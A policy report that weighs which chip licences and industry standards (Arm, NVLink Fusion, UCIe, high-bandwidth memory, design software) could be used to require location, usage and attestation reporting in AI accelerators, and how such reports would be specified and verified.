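# Using chip licences and industry standards to require safety features in AI hardware

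## Background: chip licences, standards and the features at issue

An AI accelerator is a chip built to train and run AI models. The best-known examples are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs. Accelerator makers do much of the design themselves, but they also license technology from other firms and follow shared industry standards. A safety-feature condition is a term in a licence or standard that would use this dependence to require chip makers to build in verification or usage reporting, so that an outsider can check where a chip is or how much work it has done.

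### What chip makers take from others

An instruction set architecture is the published set of commands a processor obeys, such as "add these two numbers" or "fetch this value from memory". Programmers compile software into those commands, and a program compiled for one instruction set will not run on a processor built for another. Apple has changed instruction sets three times, from Motorola's 68k to PowerPC to Intel's x86 to Arm, and each time it needed an emulation layer to run old programs. Most companies choose once and stay for decades, which is why the Foundation for American Innovation's *Who Owns the Machines?* (2026) compares the choice to pouring a foundation.

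Instruction sets differ in who controls them. Intel owned x86 for decades and declined to license it broadly. RISC-V began as a research project at UC Berkeley. A nonprofit now maintains its specification, and anyone may build a RISC-V processor without paying a royalty. Arm, a British company owned mostly by the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank, owns its instruction set and makes its money by licensing it. Arm's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026) reports revenue of $4.92 billion for the year to March 2026 and lists Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon Web Services, Meta and Microsoft among its customers. Customers typically sign for several years and pay a royalty on every chip that contains Arm's products.

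A customer that licenses a finished design from Arm gets a processor core to put in its own chip. An architecture licence only lets the customer use Arm's instruction set, and the customer must design its own core from scratch. That takes years and hundreds of engineers, so only Apple, Qualcomm, Amazon and a handful of others do it. TechCentral.ie's *Arm to compete with customers after launching AI chip* notes that a licence for a finished core is worth considerably more to Arm than an architecture licence.

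An owner that supplies a finished design can build the safety feature into it. An owner that licenses only the instruction set supplies no design, but it can specify what the customer's processor must do and then test whether the processor does it. Testing of this general kind is already part of Arm's licensing, and it matters enough to licensees that one of them, Qualcomm, went to trial over it. In October 2026 a federal jury in Delaware found that Arm had breached its architecture licence agreement with Qualcomm, though the jury awarded only $2 in damages and rejected several other claims. According to Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm wins architecture breach verdict against Arm but gets just $2*, one of Qualcomm's allegations was that Arm had withheld the Arm Compliance Kit, a set of tools for verifying processors.

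Arm's instruction set, however, is mostly used in CPUs, the general-purpose processors that sit beside an AI accelerator or are built into it. The units that do the heavy AI arithmetic usually run instructions designed by their own manufacturer.

Chip makers also license design blocks (or "IP blocks", for intellectual property), which are ready-made pieces of circuit for use inside another company's chip. A block might handle memory traffic or encryption, and Arm licenses graphics and system blocks alongside its CPU cores. A safety feature could itself be a block. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks through an accelerator, so that an attacker would have to defeat many of them. A faulty block could shut out a legitimate user, but the paper argues that engineers already manage this risk for the many other blocks in a chip.

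Interface standards set out how parts from different companies connect. JEDEC, an industry body, writes the standards for memory chips. PCI Express links an accelerator to the rest of its server, UALink links accelerators to each other, and UCIe links chiplets, the small pieces of silicon that manufacturers now combine in a single package. Technology that one company owns can later become shared. All About Circuits reports that Arm developed a specification for how chiplets should work together and then donated it to the Open Compute Project, an industry body whose board now includes Arm, AMD and Nvidia.

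### Standards bodies, patents and the FRAND promise

A standards body is an organisation in which companies, many of them competitors, agree technical specifications. *Technical Standards* (Contreras, 2022) illustrates the need for shared specifications with the Baltimore fire of 1904. Crews came from as far away as Washington but could not help because their hoses did not fit Baltimore's hydrants, and more than seventy city blocks burned. Today a single laptop may implement more than 250 standards. Standards bodies range from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which governments recognise, to small consortia that maintain one specification, such as Bluetooth or HDMI. Competition authorities have long tolerated this cooperation between rivals because its benefits are so large.

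Companies that contribute technology to a standard often patent it. A patent is standard-essential if anyone who follows the standard necessarily uses it. Standards bodies disagree about how strictly to interpret "necessarily". Some count a patent only if there is no other technical way to comply. Others also count a patent if the alternatives are too expensive to be practical, such as electrical conduit made of gold, an example Contreras reproduces.

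A manufacturer that dislikes a patent owner's terms can ordinarily design around the patent. It often can't when the patent covers part of a standard, because a product that departs from the standard will not connect to products that follow it. Suppose, for illustration, that a new interface adds $6 of value to each chip, and that before the standard is final, engineers could choose a rival circuit that is only 10 cents a chip worse than the patented one. The patent owner can then ask for at most 10 cents a chip. Once manufacturers have built their products around the standard, switching would cost them another $2 a chip, so the owner can ask for up to $2.10. The extra $2 comes from the cost of switching rather than any improvement in the invention, and lawyers call demanding it hold-up. Now suppose twenty companies each own one such patent and each asks for 50 cents a chip. The total is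 $10 a chip for an interface worth $6, a problem known as royalty stacking.

Standards bodies responded with two kinds of rules. Disclosure rules require members to reveal relevant patents, generally before the body approves the standard, so that engineers can still choose a different technology. Licensing rules require owners of essential patents to license them to everyone who implements the standard, either royalty-free or on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. Of the standards in that laptop, 75 percent came under FRAND policies and 22 percent were royalty-free. Patent pools covered the rest.

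Contreras notes that a FRAND commitment is a promise to grant a licence, not a licence itself, so a manufacturer still has to negotiate one. He adds that most of these commitments cover all the terms of the licence, not just the royalty. For instance, patent owners and manufacturers have fought over demands that the manufacturer license its own patents back. Almost no standards body defines "fair and reasonable", and many disclaim any role in deciding what it means, so how far an owner may go in attaching conditions other than price, such as requiring safety features, is open to dispute.

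FRAND also applies only to patents whose owners have made the promise to a standards body. It does not cover a technology that one company developed alone, even if everyone came to use it and it is hard to avoid. Arm never submitted its instruction set to a standards body for adoption, so FRAND does not apply to it. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, US Senators Katie Britt and Adam Schiff introduced an amendment to the annual defence bill that would require foreign owners of instruction sets to offer them to US companies on FRAND terms.

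### The features

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of a chip or its firmware that reports on, or limits, where or how people use the chip. Most designs start from a root of trust, the small protected part of a chip that holds its secret keys and checks its firmware. The root of trust can produce an attestation, a signed statement about the chip's identity, firmware or activity that an outsider can check. Location verification shows roughly where a chip is. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a version in which servers in known places exchange short messages with the chip, and the delay is used to calculate the farthest away it could be. Usage metering counts the work a chip does. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory traffic and power draw, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests regulators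 could adapt. The most intrusive feature makes the chip depend on a renewable digital permit. The chip uses up the permit as it works, then slows down or stops until it gets a new one.

The permit scheme is usually called "offline licensing", which is confusing in this context. The "licence" is a cryptographic token that lets a particular chip run. It is unrelated to a chip maker's licence to use someone else's instruction set, or to the export licence a government may require before the chip leaves the country.

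### The proposal

The simplest version of the proposal, which the rest of this report uses as its example condition, requires every data-centre accelerator using the licensed technology to sign location and usage reports with a hardware key and pass a conformance test.

The wording is deliberately narrow. It covers data-centre accelerators but not phones or gaming cards. It calls for reports, and doesn't include a switch that turns the chip off. It applies only to chips that use the licensed technology, so its reach depends entirely on how hard that technology is to do without.

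If Arm put this term into its architecture licences, a company designing an accelerator with an Arm-compatible processor would have to give each chip a protected key, build in the means of measuring location and usage, and submit the design for testing. A company that shipped chips without the feature would be in breach and might eventually lose the right to use the instruction set. Arm has made such a threat before, in an unrelated dispute. In October 2024 it gave Qualcomm 60 days' notice that it would cancel Qualcomm's architecture licence, but it later withdrew the notice. If a standards body adopted the term instead, a chip without the feature would not conform to the standard, and its maker could lose whatever the body reserves for conforming products, such as a certification mark or a patent licence from the other members.

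A safety-feature condition binds the opposite party from FRAND, so "FRAND for safety" is an inaccurate description of it. FRAND binds the owner of a technology for the benefit of the companies that use it, while a safety-feature condition binds those companies for the benefit of the public or of whoever receives the reports. A chip maker can invoke FRAND against a patent owner, but nobody can use it to demand a location report from a chip maker.

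The proposal borrows three elements from industry standards, namely a written specification, a test of whether products meet it, and contracts that reserve some benefit for products that pass. The FRAND duty does not support the condition, and where it applies it may be an obstacle, because a chip maker could argue that compulsory reporting is not a reasonable term. At present, Arm has made no FRAND promise that a new condition could break. The Britt–Schiff amendment would put Arm under a FRAND duty, so chip makers could make that argument against it. Arm would then have to show that the condition was fair and that it applied equally to all comparable licensees.

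### Who has argued for what

Most writing on hardware-enabled mechanisms expects governments to require them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 report by nineteen experts, makes the general case for governing AI through computing power. As the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence summarises it, large-scale computing power is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and very few companies supply it. Some steps in making AI chips have between one and three suppliers, whereas each of the sensitive items that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The report's suggestions include an international chip registry and reporting of the computing power that developers use for training. The licensing proposal also relies on there being few suppliers, but it targets companies one step further up the supply chain, whose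 technology the chip designers need.

Later work describes the mechanism in more detail and mostly keeps the state as enforcer. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) estimated that existing chips with common security features could support digital permits within a year. Manufacturers would have an incentive to take part because they could sell to customers whom export rules would otherwise put off limits. CNAS, a Washington think tank, recommends public research funding and export rules that exempt chips with approved features from new restrictions. It also recommends that the US standards agency NIST work with the engineering body IEEE and with ISO on security standards for AI hardware, which is the closest any of these works comes to using industry standards to require safety features. Such standards are voluntary, so chip makers can ignore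 them unless a law, a large customer or a licence requires compliance, and CNAS does not develop the licence option.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a chip company might want such features for its own commercial reasons. Some customers have bought Nvidia's gaming GPUs in bulk and wired them together to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service, and monitoring would help Nvidia keep these cheaper chips out of its more expensive market. Nvidia would then be policing its buyers, whereas a safety-feature condition needs someone upstream to police the seller. O'Gara and colleagues also argue that government bodies are more likely than companies to pursue safety without commercial incentives getting in the way, which is a reason to be wary of leaving the job to companies. That worry is fairly serious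 for Arm, which announced its own data-centre processor in March 2026, because any condition it now wrote for other makers of data-centre chips would partly be a rule for its competitors.

Congress is also focusing on exports. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to carry a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has diverted them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the definition from the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. The definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and periodic on-site audits count, so an exporter might comply without changing the chip. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that the Act was set to be included in the Senate's defence bill. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, endorsed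 a set of bills restricting chip sales to China, and negotiators were still working on the package, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). The House committee's version of the Act would apply only to exported chips. A licence condition could also cover accelerators that never leave the United States, which is probably the best reason to consider licensing seriously while export legislation is moving.

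There is no confirmed example of an architecture licence or interface standard that contains a safety-feature condition, but there is also no good basis yet for saying that none exists. Companies negotiate architecture licences in private, and outsiders learn the terms mainly when the parties sue each other. The disputes between Arm and Qualcomm have concerned royalties, verification tools and whether a licence survives the sale of a company. Licences for published specifications are easier to inspect, and they show that a legal form for such a condition is available. Arm's *TOSA Specification License*, which covers a published specification for machine-learning operations, takes effect without a signature when someone uses or copies the specification. Anyone drafting a condition should read the current terms of JEDEC, PCI Express, UCIe, UALink, RISC-V and Nvidia's NVLink Fusion programme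 before calling it the first of its kind.

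## Choosing the licence or standard to attach the condition to

Chip makers will accept a safety-feature condition only if accepting it costs them less than giving up the technology it comes with. Someone drafting a condition therefore has to begin by finding a technology that accelerator makers would struggle to leave. The ideal candidate passes five tests:

- Nobody can build a competitive accelerator without it.
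- One owner, or a small number of them, controls it.
- Substitutes are expensive or take years to develop.
- The owner can change its terms for future products.
- The owner's terms also bind companies that make chips in other countries.

The cost of substitutes probably matters most. Suppose the example condition costs a maker $10 a chip in extra circuitry, testing and lost sales, and the maker sells two million accelerators a year, for a total of $20 million a year. If the maker can replace the licensed part for $30 million, it recovers that money in eighteen months, so it gives up the licence. If replacing the part costs $500 million and delays the next accelerator by a year, it accepts the condition.

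Control over future terms matters because licences often run for years, and an owner can rarely add a duty to a licence that a customer has already signed. The owner usually has to wait until customers want the next version. None of the technologies below passes all five tests, though some come much closer than others.

### Instruction sets mostly miss the accelerator

Arm does well on ownership and reach. It alone sets the terms for its instruction set, and its licensees include Samsung in South Korea and MediaTek in Taiwan as well as the big American companies. Arm's annual report lists 56 Total Access licences and 329 Flexible Access licences in March 2026, up from 44 and 314 a year earlier. These packages cover a range of Arm designs, and Arm can propose new terms each time it negotiates one. Its bargaining power is limited because five customers, including Arm China and Arm's parent,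 SoftBank, supply about 57 percent of its revenue. Losing even one of the others would hurt its business.

However, accelerators barely need Arm's instruction set. Nvidia's GPUs do their arithmetic in thousands of small units that run Nvidia's own instructions. Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Huawei's Ascend chips also run instructions that their makers defined. Programmers rarely notice, because they write in a higher-level language such as Nvidia's CUDA, which the maker's software translates. The makers don't license these instruction sets from anyone else, so there is no licence to attach a condition to.

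Arm, x86 and RISC-V matter mainly for the processors around the arithmetic units. A host processor feeds data and instructions to the accelerators in a server, and small control cores inside each accelerator start the chip, manage its power and schedule its work. According to *Sustaining Standards Leadership*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, Nvidia began replacing its own control cores with RISC-V ones in 2015, and by October 2024 it expected to ship a billion of them. The CUDA cores, which do the arithmetic, run Nvidia's own instruction set, so the report is wrong to say that they rely on RISC-V.

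An Arm condition would therefore fall mostly on host processors, but the example condition covers accelerators "using the licensed technology". If the host is a separate chip, the accelerator beside it arguably doesn't use Arm's technology. The drafter could extend the wording to accelerators sold or deployed with an Arm-based host. But the host can only provide evidence about itself and the work it sends out, so it can't show where the accelerator went if someone moves it to another server. The accelerator still needs its own key, and Arm has no control over that part of the design.

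The x86 instruction set is a worse candidate. Intel and AMD control it, and each depends on the other. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Licenses NVLink Memory Ports To CPU And Accelerator Makers* recounts that AMD cloned Intel's instruction set, sued for the right to use it, and settled with a cross-licence. Neither company can easily impose a new duty on the other, and because both sell finished processors, they have hardly any licensees to bind. They could agree to build reporting into their host processors, but that would be a joint product decision by two competitors. Their largest customers could also respond by using more Arm-based processors, which Amazon, Google and Microsoft already design for themselves.

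No owner can make use of the RISC-V specification conditional on safety features, because it was designed to be free for anyone to use and modify. Companies such as SiFive and Tenstorrent license finished RISC-V processor designs and could put a safety term in those licences. But a customer that disliked the term could license a design from another company or build its own core from the public specification.

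### RISC-V as a test of exit

RISC-V also provides the best evidence of how companies behave when they fear a government will attach political terms to chip technology. In late 2019 the foundation that maintained the instruction set decided to move from Delaware to Switzerland, although no government had yet restricted RISC-V. The foundation's chief executive, Calista Redmond, told Reuters that members were "concerned about possible geopolitical disruption", according to Mott in *RISC-V Plans to Move From the US to Switzerland*. CSIS adds that the foundation wanted to avoid breaching US sanctions against Huawei and other Chinese members.

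The members' concern was reasonable. In 2023 some US lawmakers pressed the Biden administration to restrict American companies from working on RISC-V. The Standard's *US-China tech war* reported that this could upend how the technology industry collaborates across borders. Senator Marco Rubio, in a statement reproduced by Evertiq, accused China of developing open-source chip architecture "to dodge our sanctions". TechCentral reported that the head of RISC-V International, as the foundation is now called, replied that restrictions would slow the development of better chips. In April 2024 the Commerce Department said it was reviewing the national security implications.

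By then Washington had few options. CSIS points out that the United States can't stop a Swiss organisation from publishing a specification, nor can it decide which countries take part. It could bar American companies from participating, but Chinese companies would carry on without them and gain influence over the design. If the foundation had stayed in Delaware, the government could at least have regulated it.

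Many Chinese companies adopted RISC-V. *Tech war* (Pan, 2022) described a growing group of Chinese chip designers using it to save on licence fees and to limit the damage if sanctions cut them off from Arm and x86. By 2025, 12 of RISC-V International's 24 premier members were Chinese and 9 were American. Nine Chinese design firms, including Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, formed an alliance in 2023 to share RISC-V patents. RISC-V appeals to companies elsewhere for the same reasons. An executive at the Swiss start-up Synthara told Swissinfo that chip companies no longer depend on the British government's permission to use Arm technology.

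The association itself is unlikely to impose a safety-feature condition. According to Swissinfo, it does not try to influence who uses the instruction set or for what purpose. If it did impose a condition, members could keep using the specifications it has already published.

The risk of driving companies from Arm to RISC-V is smaller than this history might suggest. Companies also chose RISC-V because it is cheap and easy to customise, so the association's growth from 236 members in 2019 to more than 4,600 in 2025 doesn't measure how many were trying to avoid political terms. RISC-V has also done best in small embedded processors, and CSIS thinks it will need at least ten years to compete with Arm and x86 in mainstream consumer electronics. RISC-V International's *RISC-V Annual Report 2025* (2026) cites a more optimistic projection by the research firm SHD Group, in which RISC-V's market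 penetration rises from 2.5 percent in 2021 to 33.7 percent in 2031. That projection is weak evidence about host processors for AI servers, where decades of existing software favour the older instruction sets.

Accelerator makers could probably escape an Arm licence condition on control cores within a design generation or two by switching to non-Arm cores, because control cores run the maker's own firmware and few customers would notice the change. A condition on host processors could last much longer, but the safety feature has to go inside the accelerator, where Arm has the least leverage.

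### Arm's own chips

For most of its history, Arm licensed designs to chip makers and did not sell chips itself. Its royalties gave it an interest in every licensee's success. A licensor in that position can ask all its customers to accept the same safety requirement without gaining an advantage over any of them.

Arm gave up part of this neutrality in March 2026, when it announced the AGI CPU, a data-centre processor that it designed and will sell under its own name. In July, *Arm readies AGI CPU shipments, eyes 3Q stream in fiscal 2028* (Wang, 2026) reported that Arm was preparing to ship it by the end of the year and would list chip sales as a separate category of revenue from fiscal 2028. Arm's revenue is under $5 billion, but eWeek's *‘A Defining Moment’* gives its projection that the AGI CPU could bring in $15 billion a year within five years, out of total revenue of $25 billion. If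 that happens, Arm will earn most of its revenue from a product that competes with its customers' products.

At the launch, a Reuters journalist asked whether Arm's own chip designers would get new technology before outside customers, according to a transcript that Arm (2026) published. Chief executive Rene Haas replied that long-term agreements fix the delivery schedule for outside customers and that "nobody is going to get anything any earlier internally". He also argued that the market is large enough for everyone and that Arm doesn't mind whether a customer buys a design, a larger pre-assembled subsystem or a finished chip.

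Haas's answer deals with timing, but a safety-feature condition also raises the question of whether Arm would have to follow its own rule, since it doesn't need a licence from itself. As worded, the example condition wouldn't apply to Arm's AGI CPU, because that is a host processor, not an accelerator. It could burden Nvidia and Amazon, which sell or rent out accelerators together with their own Arm-based processors. Compliance may also cost Arm unusually little. Prior (2026) noted in *Jury Rules Against Arm Holdings* that Arm had agreed with the security company Axiado to embed secure control modules in its AGI CPU server platform. If a future condition required something these modules already do, competitors would have good reason to suspect that Arm had written the rule to suit its own product.

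Bloomberg's *Arm Is Said to Face US Antitrust Probe Over Chip Technology* (2026) reported in May that the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating whether Arm would refuse licences for processor designs or lower their quality. Arm's annual report lists as a principal risk that customers who see a conflict may withhold their product plans, take legal action, or move to another architecture.

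The chip-industry site xpu.pub expects Arm's chip sales to cause little new friction with licensees, because big cloud companies that design their own Arm processors lose nothing when Arm sells chips to others, and some might prefer to buy a finished chip. That is plausible for ordinary licensing, but less so once Arm adds duties to the licence, because a licensee that trusts Arm on price may still object to sending usage data through a scheme that a competitor designed. Arm could reduce the problem by putting its own chips through the same test at the same independent laboratory, and by having the reports go to someone other than Arm.

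### Links between accelerators

The connections between accelerators look more promising than instruction sets. A large AI model doesn't fit on one chip, so the accelerators working on it must exchange data constantly, and a slow link leaves expensive chips idle. Nvidia introduced its own link, NVLink, in 2016 because PCI Express was too slow. The 2024 version lets 72 GPUs exchange data at 1,800 gigabytes a second each, so they behave almost like one very large chip.

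NVLink Fusion is Nvidia's programme for licensing this technology to companies that make their own processors and accelerators. It passes more of the five tests than Arm does. Nvidia alone owns the technology, and it plans three more generations of NVLink, one a year, so it could introduce new terms quickly. Partners include Intel, Arm, Fujitsu, Samsung, MediaTek and the start-up d-Matrix. Nvidia supports host processors that use Arm, x86 or RISC-V, so a chip maker couldn't avoid a condition in this licence by changing its instruction set.

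Amazon, the most important adopter, plans to use NVLink Fusion with Trainium4, its next-generation accelerator. Companies outside the United States are also joining the programme. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that the South Korean company Rebellions would use NVLink Fusion to combine Korean-designed AI processors with Nvidia's infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia pours $3.5 billion into MediaTek* describes an investment in a Taiwanese company that will adopt it for custom accelerators.

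Nvidia licenses NVLink and also supplies the bridge chiplet that connects a custom accelerator to it. In principle, Nvidia could put a signing key and a reporting circuit in that chiplet, so the customer would have much less to build. The chiplet could measure traffic between accelerators, but not the arithmetic inside them.

A condition attached to NVLink Fusion would bind the companies that want to connect to Nvidia's system, but not Nvidia itself, the biggest seller of AI accelerators, unless it separately promised to follow the same rule. Nvidia also has little commercial reason to burden these companies, because it opened NVLink to outsiders to attract those that might otherwise build around a rival link.

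UALink is the main open rival to NVLink. When Nvidia launched NVLink Fusion, Alcorn reported in *Nvidia announces NVLink Fusion to allow custom CPUs and AI Accelerators* that Broadcom, AMD and Intel had not joined and belonged to the UALink consortium instead. Intel has since joined Nvidia's list of partners. In December 2026, Shilov reported in *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches* that the chip company Marvell had abandoned switches built specifically for UALink. Marvell will concentrate on Ethernet, the standard used in most computer networks, including a version that carries UALink traffic.

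A condition in UALink's specification would therefore be unlikely to bind anyone. The consortium's members would have to agree to it, and companies are already leaving for other technologies even without a safety requirement. UALink's trouble strengthens Nvidia's position somewhat, since companies that want a link built for accelerators have one fewer alternative. But Marvell's decision suggests that Ethernet is becoming a serious substitute for both UALink and NVLink, and nobody owns Ethernet the way Nvidia owns NVLink.

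PCI Express is much more widely used, connecting accelerators, storage and network cards to host processors in most servers. At the launch of the AGI CPU, an Arm executive said the company chose the sixth generation of PCI Express because it was the furthest along of the standard designs Arm could license when work began. Replacing PCI Express everywhere would be very expensive.

Even so, the standard is poorly suited to the example condition. Hundreds of companies belong to the group that maintains it, and they would have to approve a rule for one kind of device, though many of them make products unrelated to AI. A maker that objected could keep using the existing generation of the standard to connect to the host, where speed matters less, and use a private link between accelerators. Nvidia adopted a private link between its accelerators a decade ago for purely technical reasons.

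### Chiplets, memory and link circuits

UCIe is the standard for connecting chiplets in one package. Its founders include AMD, Arm, Google Cloud, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Samsung and the chip manufacturer TSMC, according to *The Chiplet Shift* (2025), a survey by the law firm Baker Botts. A rule that all of them accepted would cover much of the industry, but it would also bind them, and any of them could block it or weaken it. UCIe also has no central scheme for licensing members' patents, so the consortium has no master licence to which it could add a safety condition.

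UCIe is also easiest to avoid for the largest accelerator makers, the companies that matter most. A standard connection is valuable when chiplets come from different suppliers, but a company that designs every chiplet in its accelerator can use a private connection, and the largest makers have the engineers to develop one. A UCIe condition would probably burden smaller companies that assemble accelerators from other companies' parts the most. Nvidia uses UCIe to connect its bridge chiplet, but it could put the same condition directly in its own licence and avoid negotiating with the consortium.

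High-bandwidth memory is the closest thing to a physical component that every accelerator needs. It consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor, which can read data from them far faster than from ordinary memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply nearly all of it. An accelerator for training large models would perform much worse with other kinds of memory.

JEDEC, which writes the standard, is in a weaker position than those three suppliers. Its members include both the companies that make memory and the companies that buy it, so accelerator makers would help decide whether to impose the duty on themselves. The standard also describes how memory behaves and how a processor communicates with it, so a requirement that the processor report its location would be out of place there. The two could be joined technically, since *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*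 suggests hiding security circuits in the logic layer of a memory stack, where an attacker would find them hard to reach. But it proposes them as part of an off-switch, which goes well beyond the reporting in the example condition.

The three memory makers could instead put the duty in their sales contracts and supply memory only for accelerators that pass the test. This would reach more companies than a JEDEC rule, but the competitors would have to act together, or one would have to risk losing orders to the other two. Large buyers are moving towards customised memory. Nvidia has announced its own version, NVHBM, with Amazon's chip-design subsidiary Annapurna Labs as its first partner. Such private designs could make a shared standard less important over time, though memory makers would presumably still have to manufacture them.

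Accelerator makers can also license the circuits for high-speed links as design blocks. These circuits, which are hard to design correctly, turn data into a very fast stream of electrical signals and recover it at the other end. Synopsys and Cadence sell such blocks, and a supplier could include the reporting circuit in the block. The reporting circuit's size shouldn't be an obstacle. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* estimates that each of its much more ambitious security blocks would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5 percent of an Nvidia H100.

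As with UCIe, the condition would mostly bind companies without the staff to design their own links. Nvidia makes its own links and licenses them to others. A smaller company could switch suppliers unless all the main ones adopted the same condition. Changing a link block late in a design can delay a chip by months, so the company might accept the condition for its current chip and switch suppliers for the next.

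Synopsys and Cadence also sell the software that engineers use to design chips, which gives them much more leverage over their customers. Together with Siemens they dominate this market, and every advanced accelerator depends on their software. Pan noted in a 2022 report that this dependence would leave Chinese companies exposed to US sanctions even if they used RISC-V. Judged only by the five tests, a design-software licence may be the best place for a condition. But the condition would have less to do with the licensed product there than anywhere else, and a software supplier that dictated the features of its customers' chips would invite complaints that it was abusing its position.

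### What four accelerators depend on

The table applies these findings to four leading accelerator families, assuming that an Arm condition extends to accelerators that companies sell or deploy with Arm-based hosts. It omits PCI Express and UCIe, the standards on which a large maker could most easily limit its dependence.

| Accelerator | Arithmetic cores | Host and control processors | Links between accelerators | Memory | Conditions that could bind it |
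|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | Nvidia's own instruction set | Nvidia's Arm-based hosts or x86 hosts; RISC-V control cores | NVLink, which Nvidia owns | High-bandwidth memory from outside suppliers | Arm, for systems with Arm-based hosts; high-bandwidth memory |
| Google TPUs | Google's own instruction set | x86 hosts or Google's Arm-based hosts | Google's own links | High-bandwidth memory from outside suppliers | High-bandwidth memory; Arm, for some systems |
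| Amazon Trainium | Amazon's own instruction set | Amazon's Arm-based Graviton hosts or x86 hosts | Amazon's own links, with NVLink Fusion planned for Trainium4 | High-bandwidth memory from outside suppliers; custom memory planned with Nvidia | NVLink Fusion, from Trainium4; Arm; high-bandwidth memory |
| Huawei Ascend | Huawei's own instruction set | Huawei's own Arm-compatible processors | Huawei's own links | Huawei's own high-bandwidth memory in newer chips | Probably none in practice |

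Huawei's row shows what a company can do when it loses access to outside technology. The United States began restricting Huawei's access to American technology in 2019 and limited China's access to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. In September 2025 Huawei announced high-bandwidth memory of its own design for its next Ascend chips, and published the specification of its own link, UnifiedBus, for others to use. It still relies on Arm's instruction set for its host processors, but it has said that its licence for the Armv8 version is permanent. If so, Arm could not use a renewal to add a condition. Huawei also helps steer the development of RISC-V, an alternative instruction set it could move to.

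New terms in Arm's licences would also have limited reach among other Chinese companies. Arm needs export licences to supply its most powerful processor designs to China, and these licences can be hard to get, so it has been supplying less powerful designs there instead. Export controls have therefore already removed much of the dependence on Arm that a licence condition would rely on.

Many companies would probably accept a reporting duty that costs a few dollars a chip, as long as it stayed cheap and their customers accepted it. Amazon or Rebellions, for example, would compare it with the cost of designing a new link. Huawei was in a different position. It spent years and enormous sums on replacements because it had lost access to the originals, and its government wanted it to succeed.

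The choice therefore depends on whose accelerators the drafter most wants to cover. NVLink Fusion is the best starting point for covering companies that design custom accelerators, including Amazon from Trainium4 onwards. It doesn't cover Google's TPUs, and it covers Nvidia's own GPUs only if Nvidia volunteers. Arm's licence could reach some of the systems that Nvidia, Google and Amazon build, through their host processors, but Arm's own chips give it a conflict of interest. Design software would reach all three companies' accelerators, but a condition in its licence would have little to do with the software itself. High-bandwidth memory also reaches all three, and it sits right beside the processor that the condition is meant to cover. The leverage there belongs mainly to three memory makers, who have no evident reason to use it unless a government or their largest customers ask.

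## Specifying the feature: location, usage and identity reports

The example condition requires a chip maker to "sign location and usage reports with a hardware key and pass a conformance test", which is too vague to design a chip from. A chip could satisfy it by signing whatever country its owner entered in a settings page, or by reporting its usage only as "high". Before a maker can build the feature and a laboratory can test it, the condition must specify what each report contains, how large an error is acceptable, how often the chip must report, what a missing report means and what kinds of tampering the feature must withstand.

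The specification also has to separate the maker's job from the operator's. A maker can build a chip that can answer a location server, but only the data centre's operator can let the server's messages through the firewall.

### Proving which chip is reporting

A report is worth little unless its reader knows which chip sent it. Attestation settles this with two linked keys. The chip signs with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one. It takes four steps:

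1. The chip's root of trust creates the pair of keys and keeps the private one.
2. The maker issues a certificate, a signed statement that the public key belongs to a particular genuine chip.
3. An outsider who wants a report sends a challenge containing a fresh random number.
4. The root of trust signs the random number together with the report, and the outsider checks the signature against the certificate.

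The random number stops an owner from recording an accurate reply in March and replaying it in June. A condition should probably also require the chip to make its own keys, because a factory that creates keys can keep copies. O'Gara and colleagues describe such a chip, whereas Nvidia fuses keys into each H100 at the factory, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

A valid signature shows that the chip sent the report, but altered firmware could make the chip sign a false one. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two common protections against this. Secure boot makes the chip refuse firmware that its maker hasn't signed, and rollback protection stops the owner from reinstalling an old version with a known flaw. Neither protection is perfect. For example, an attacker with physical access to the chip can disturb its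 power supply at the exact moment it checks the firmware's signature, which causes some chips to accept forged firmware.

Most accelerators can't run the whole exchange themselves, so the host CPU does it for them, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an undated implementation guide. The CPU should only pass along messages that the accelerator has signed. A conformance test therefore needs to check that the CPU can't produce a valid reply after someone removes the accelerator.

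Chip makers can build on existing designs and standards. Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed as a design block for data-centre chips. It gives the chip an identity, records which firmware the chip loaded and signs evidence of both. OpenTitan, which Google started and the not-for-profit company lowRISC manages, offers open designs for a root of trust that can be a separate security chip or part of a larger one. SPDM (the Security Protocol and Data Model), a specification from the industry body DMTF, defines the messages one component sends another to request its certificate, challenge it and request signed measurements. If the condition adopted SPDM's message format, a laboratory could use much the same test software on every maker's chips. But none of the three determines a chip's location or counts its operations, so the drafter still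 has to define the location and usage reports.

### Working out where the chip is

Delay-based location verification relies on the speed of light, which limits signals in optical fibre to about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a challenge to a chip and receives the signed reply 10 milliseconds later. The signal travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 km from the server. That rules out mainland China, which is roughly twice as far away. The same delay to a server in Taipei would not rule out mainland China, because the coast is about 200 km away. To do so, the Taipei server would need a reply within about 1 millisecond, which would put the chip within 100 km.

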